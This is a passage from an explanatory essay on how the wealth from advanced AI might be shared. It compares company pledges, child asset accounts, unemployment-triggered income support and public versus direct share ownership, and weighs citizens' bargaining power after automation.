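| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Non-profits or groups the fund selects | Pledge, subject to a shareholder vote |
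| SpaceX shares | Elon Musk | American children | Promise |

Even a large donation comes to little per person when it is divided among everyone. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) reports that Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing at a value of $1.5 to $2 trillion, so 5% would be worth $75 to $100 billion. If the fund held $100 billion and paid out 5% each year, it could give every American about $15, or 100,000 people who had lost their jobs $50,000 each. Such a fund can therefore do far more by concentrating on people who have lost work, but someone then has to decide who qualifies. Under Musk's promise, no one has to decide, because a billionaire's child would get the same share, worth about $150, as a laid-off clerk's child.

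Mother Jones calls such pledges a misdirect because they don't answer people's concerns about jobs and the speed of AI development, and they leave the companies to police themselves. This criticism is fair if the shares replace regulation. But safety rules don't provide people with income, so the two are not really alternatives.

Company proposals are also not commitments. OpenAI describes the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) as early and exploratory. It has offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. Tech Policy Press contrasts the proposals with OpenAI's successful lobbying for a veto of SB 1047, a California bill that included safety audits and a public computing cluster. A more sympathetic reading is that OpenAI mainly objected to a state regulating AI on its own. A company could most simply show that it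 means its proposals by supporting a bill that made them compulsory.

### Before or after the loss

Redistribution takes some of what people earn or own and gives it to others. Predistribution spreads assets, skills and bargaining power more widely, so that incomes are less unequal in the first place. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* argues for predistribution, drawing on John Rawls, who preferred a "property-owning democracy", where capital is widely held, to a welfare state. A welfare state can guarantee everyone a minimum and still leave most of the wealth, and the political influence it buys, with a few people. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President Vance said that Trump also preferred pre-distribution to giving away cash.

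Assets grow slowly. At 6% a year, $1,000 in a child's account becomes about $2,850 after 18 years. A worker who got the same amount today and lost her job in five years would have about $1,340. For this reason, Anthropic's framework recommends starting the accounts before any disruption is visible, and acknowledges that they can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

For those losses it recommends income support that depends on the unemployment rate. At around 10%, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer. If the rate rose above any past level, the government would have to consider new taxes and perhaps a basic income. With an automatic trigger, people don't have to wait for lawmakers to agree, but the unemployment rate can miss much of the damage. If 5 people in a workforce of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 5%. If 10 of the others lose their jobs and give up looking,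 official statistics no longer count them in the workforce, and the rate is 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. The framework would therefore also track wages and the size of the workforce.

Benefits for people who lose a job also exclude those who never had one, and young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen mainly because employers are hiring less. Anthropic proposes separate monthly payments for new entrants who have searched for some time without finding work.

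Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, ask why a government should buy shares for people who could use a basic income to buy their own. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots able to do most human work.) One answer is that people may save too little because they're used to being able to work. A second is that a large public fund may invest more cheaply and use its votes more effectively than millions of small shareholders. A third is that widespread ownership makes everyone safer from a few very powerful owners, but no single buyer has much reason to consider this benefit to others.

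This third reason seems the strongest, though it supports only shares that carry votes. If founders keep 51% of the votes, the public can hold the other 49% and still lose every decision. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* goes further, arguing that basic income, basic capital and centralised wealth funds all leave concentrated power unchecked. It calls for households to own assets directly and have a say in how companies run, and for payments to reflect the contributions of workers, communities and content creators.

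Bargaining power is also easier to use early. Suppose an AI system will save a company $10 million a year, but the company needs its staff's help for a year to get the system working. During that year, a union could demand a written agreement to share the savings or retrain people for other jobs. Once the system works, the staff have much less to offer in return. Unlike a child's account, such an agreement could pay out straight away, but it covers only people who already have a job and a union.

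### When a strike would change nothing

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on payments from the state can't put pressure on it by striking. Trammell and Ho describe the same worry about a basic income but think it may be too fatalistic. Every rich country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Those payments last partly because taxes paid by rich people help fund the courts that punish rich tax evaders.

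The comparison with pensioners holds only in part. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and the workers who support them expect to be old one day. People without work could still vote, so a dividend could last as long as elections did. But the owners of robots would have no reason to expect to need the dividend themselves. In Alaska, the governor halved the payment even though residents had both votes and jobs.

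Ownership offers more protection, because a shareholder has a vote and a legal claim to dividends wherever the company moves. Trammell and Ho rank shares that people own themselves above a public wealth fund, and a public fund above a basic income. What they call kill switches would give citizens the most control, by letting each person shut down some of the machines. This would restore something like the power to strike, though they acknowledge immense risks if a government did it badly. A switch could also make its owner a target for threats.

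Even directly owned shares depend on courts and lawmakers for protection. The Sanders bill would take half of some companies' stock from its current owners by law, and a later government could take the public's half the same way. Several funds that answer to different bodies would be harder to seize than the single fund the bill proposes, which would be managed by seven people nominated by the president.
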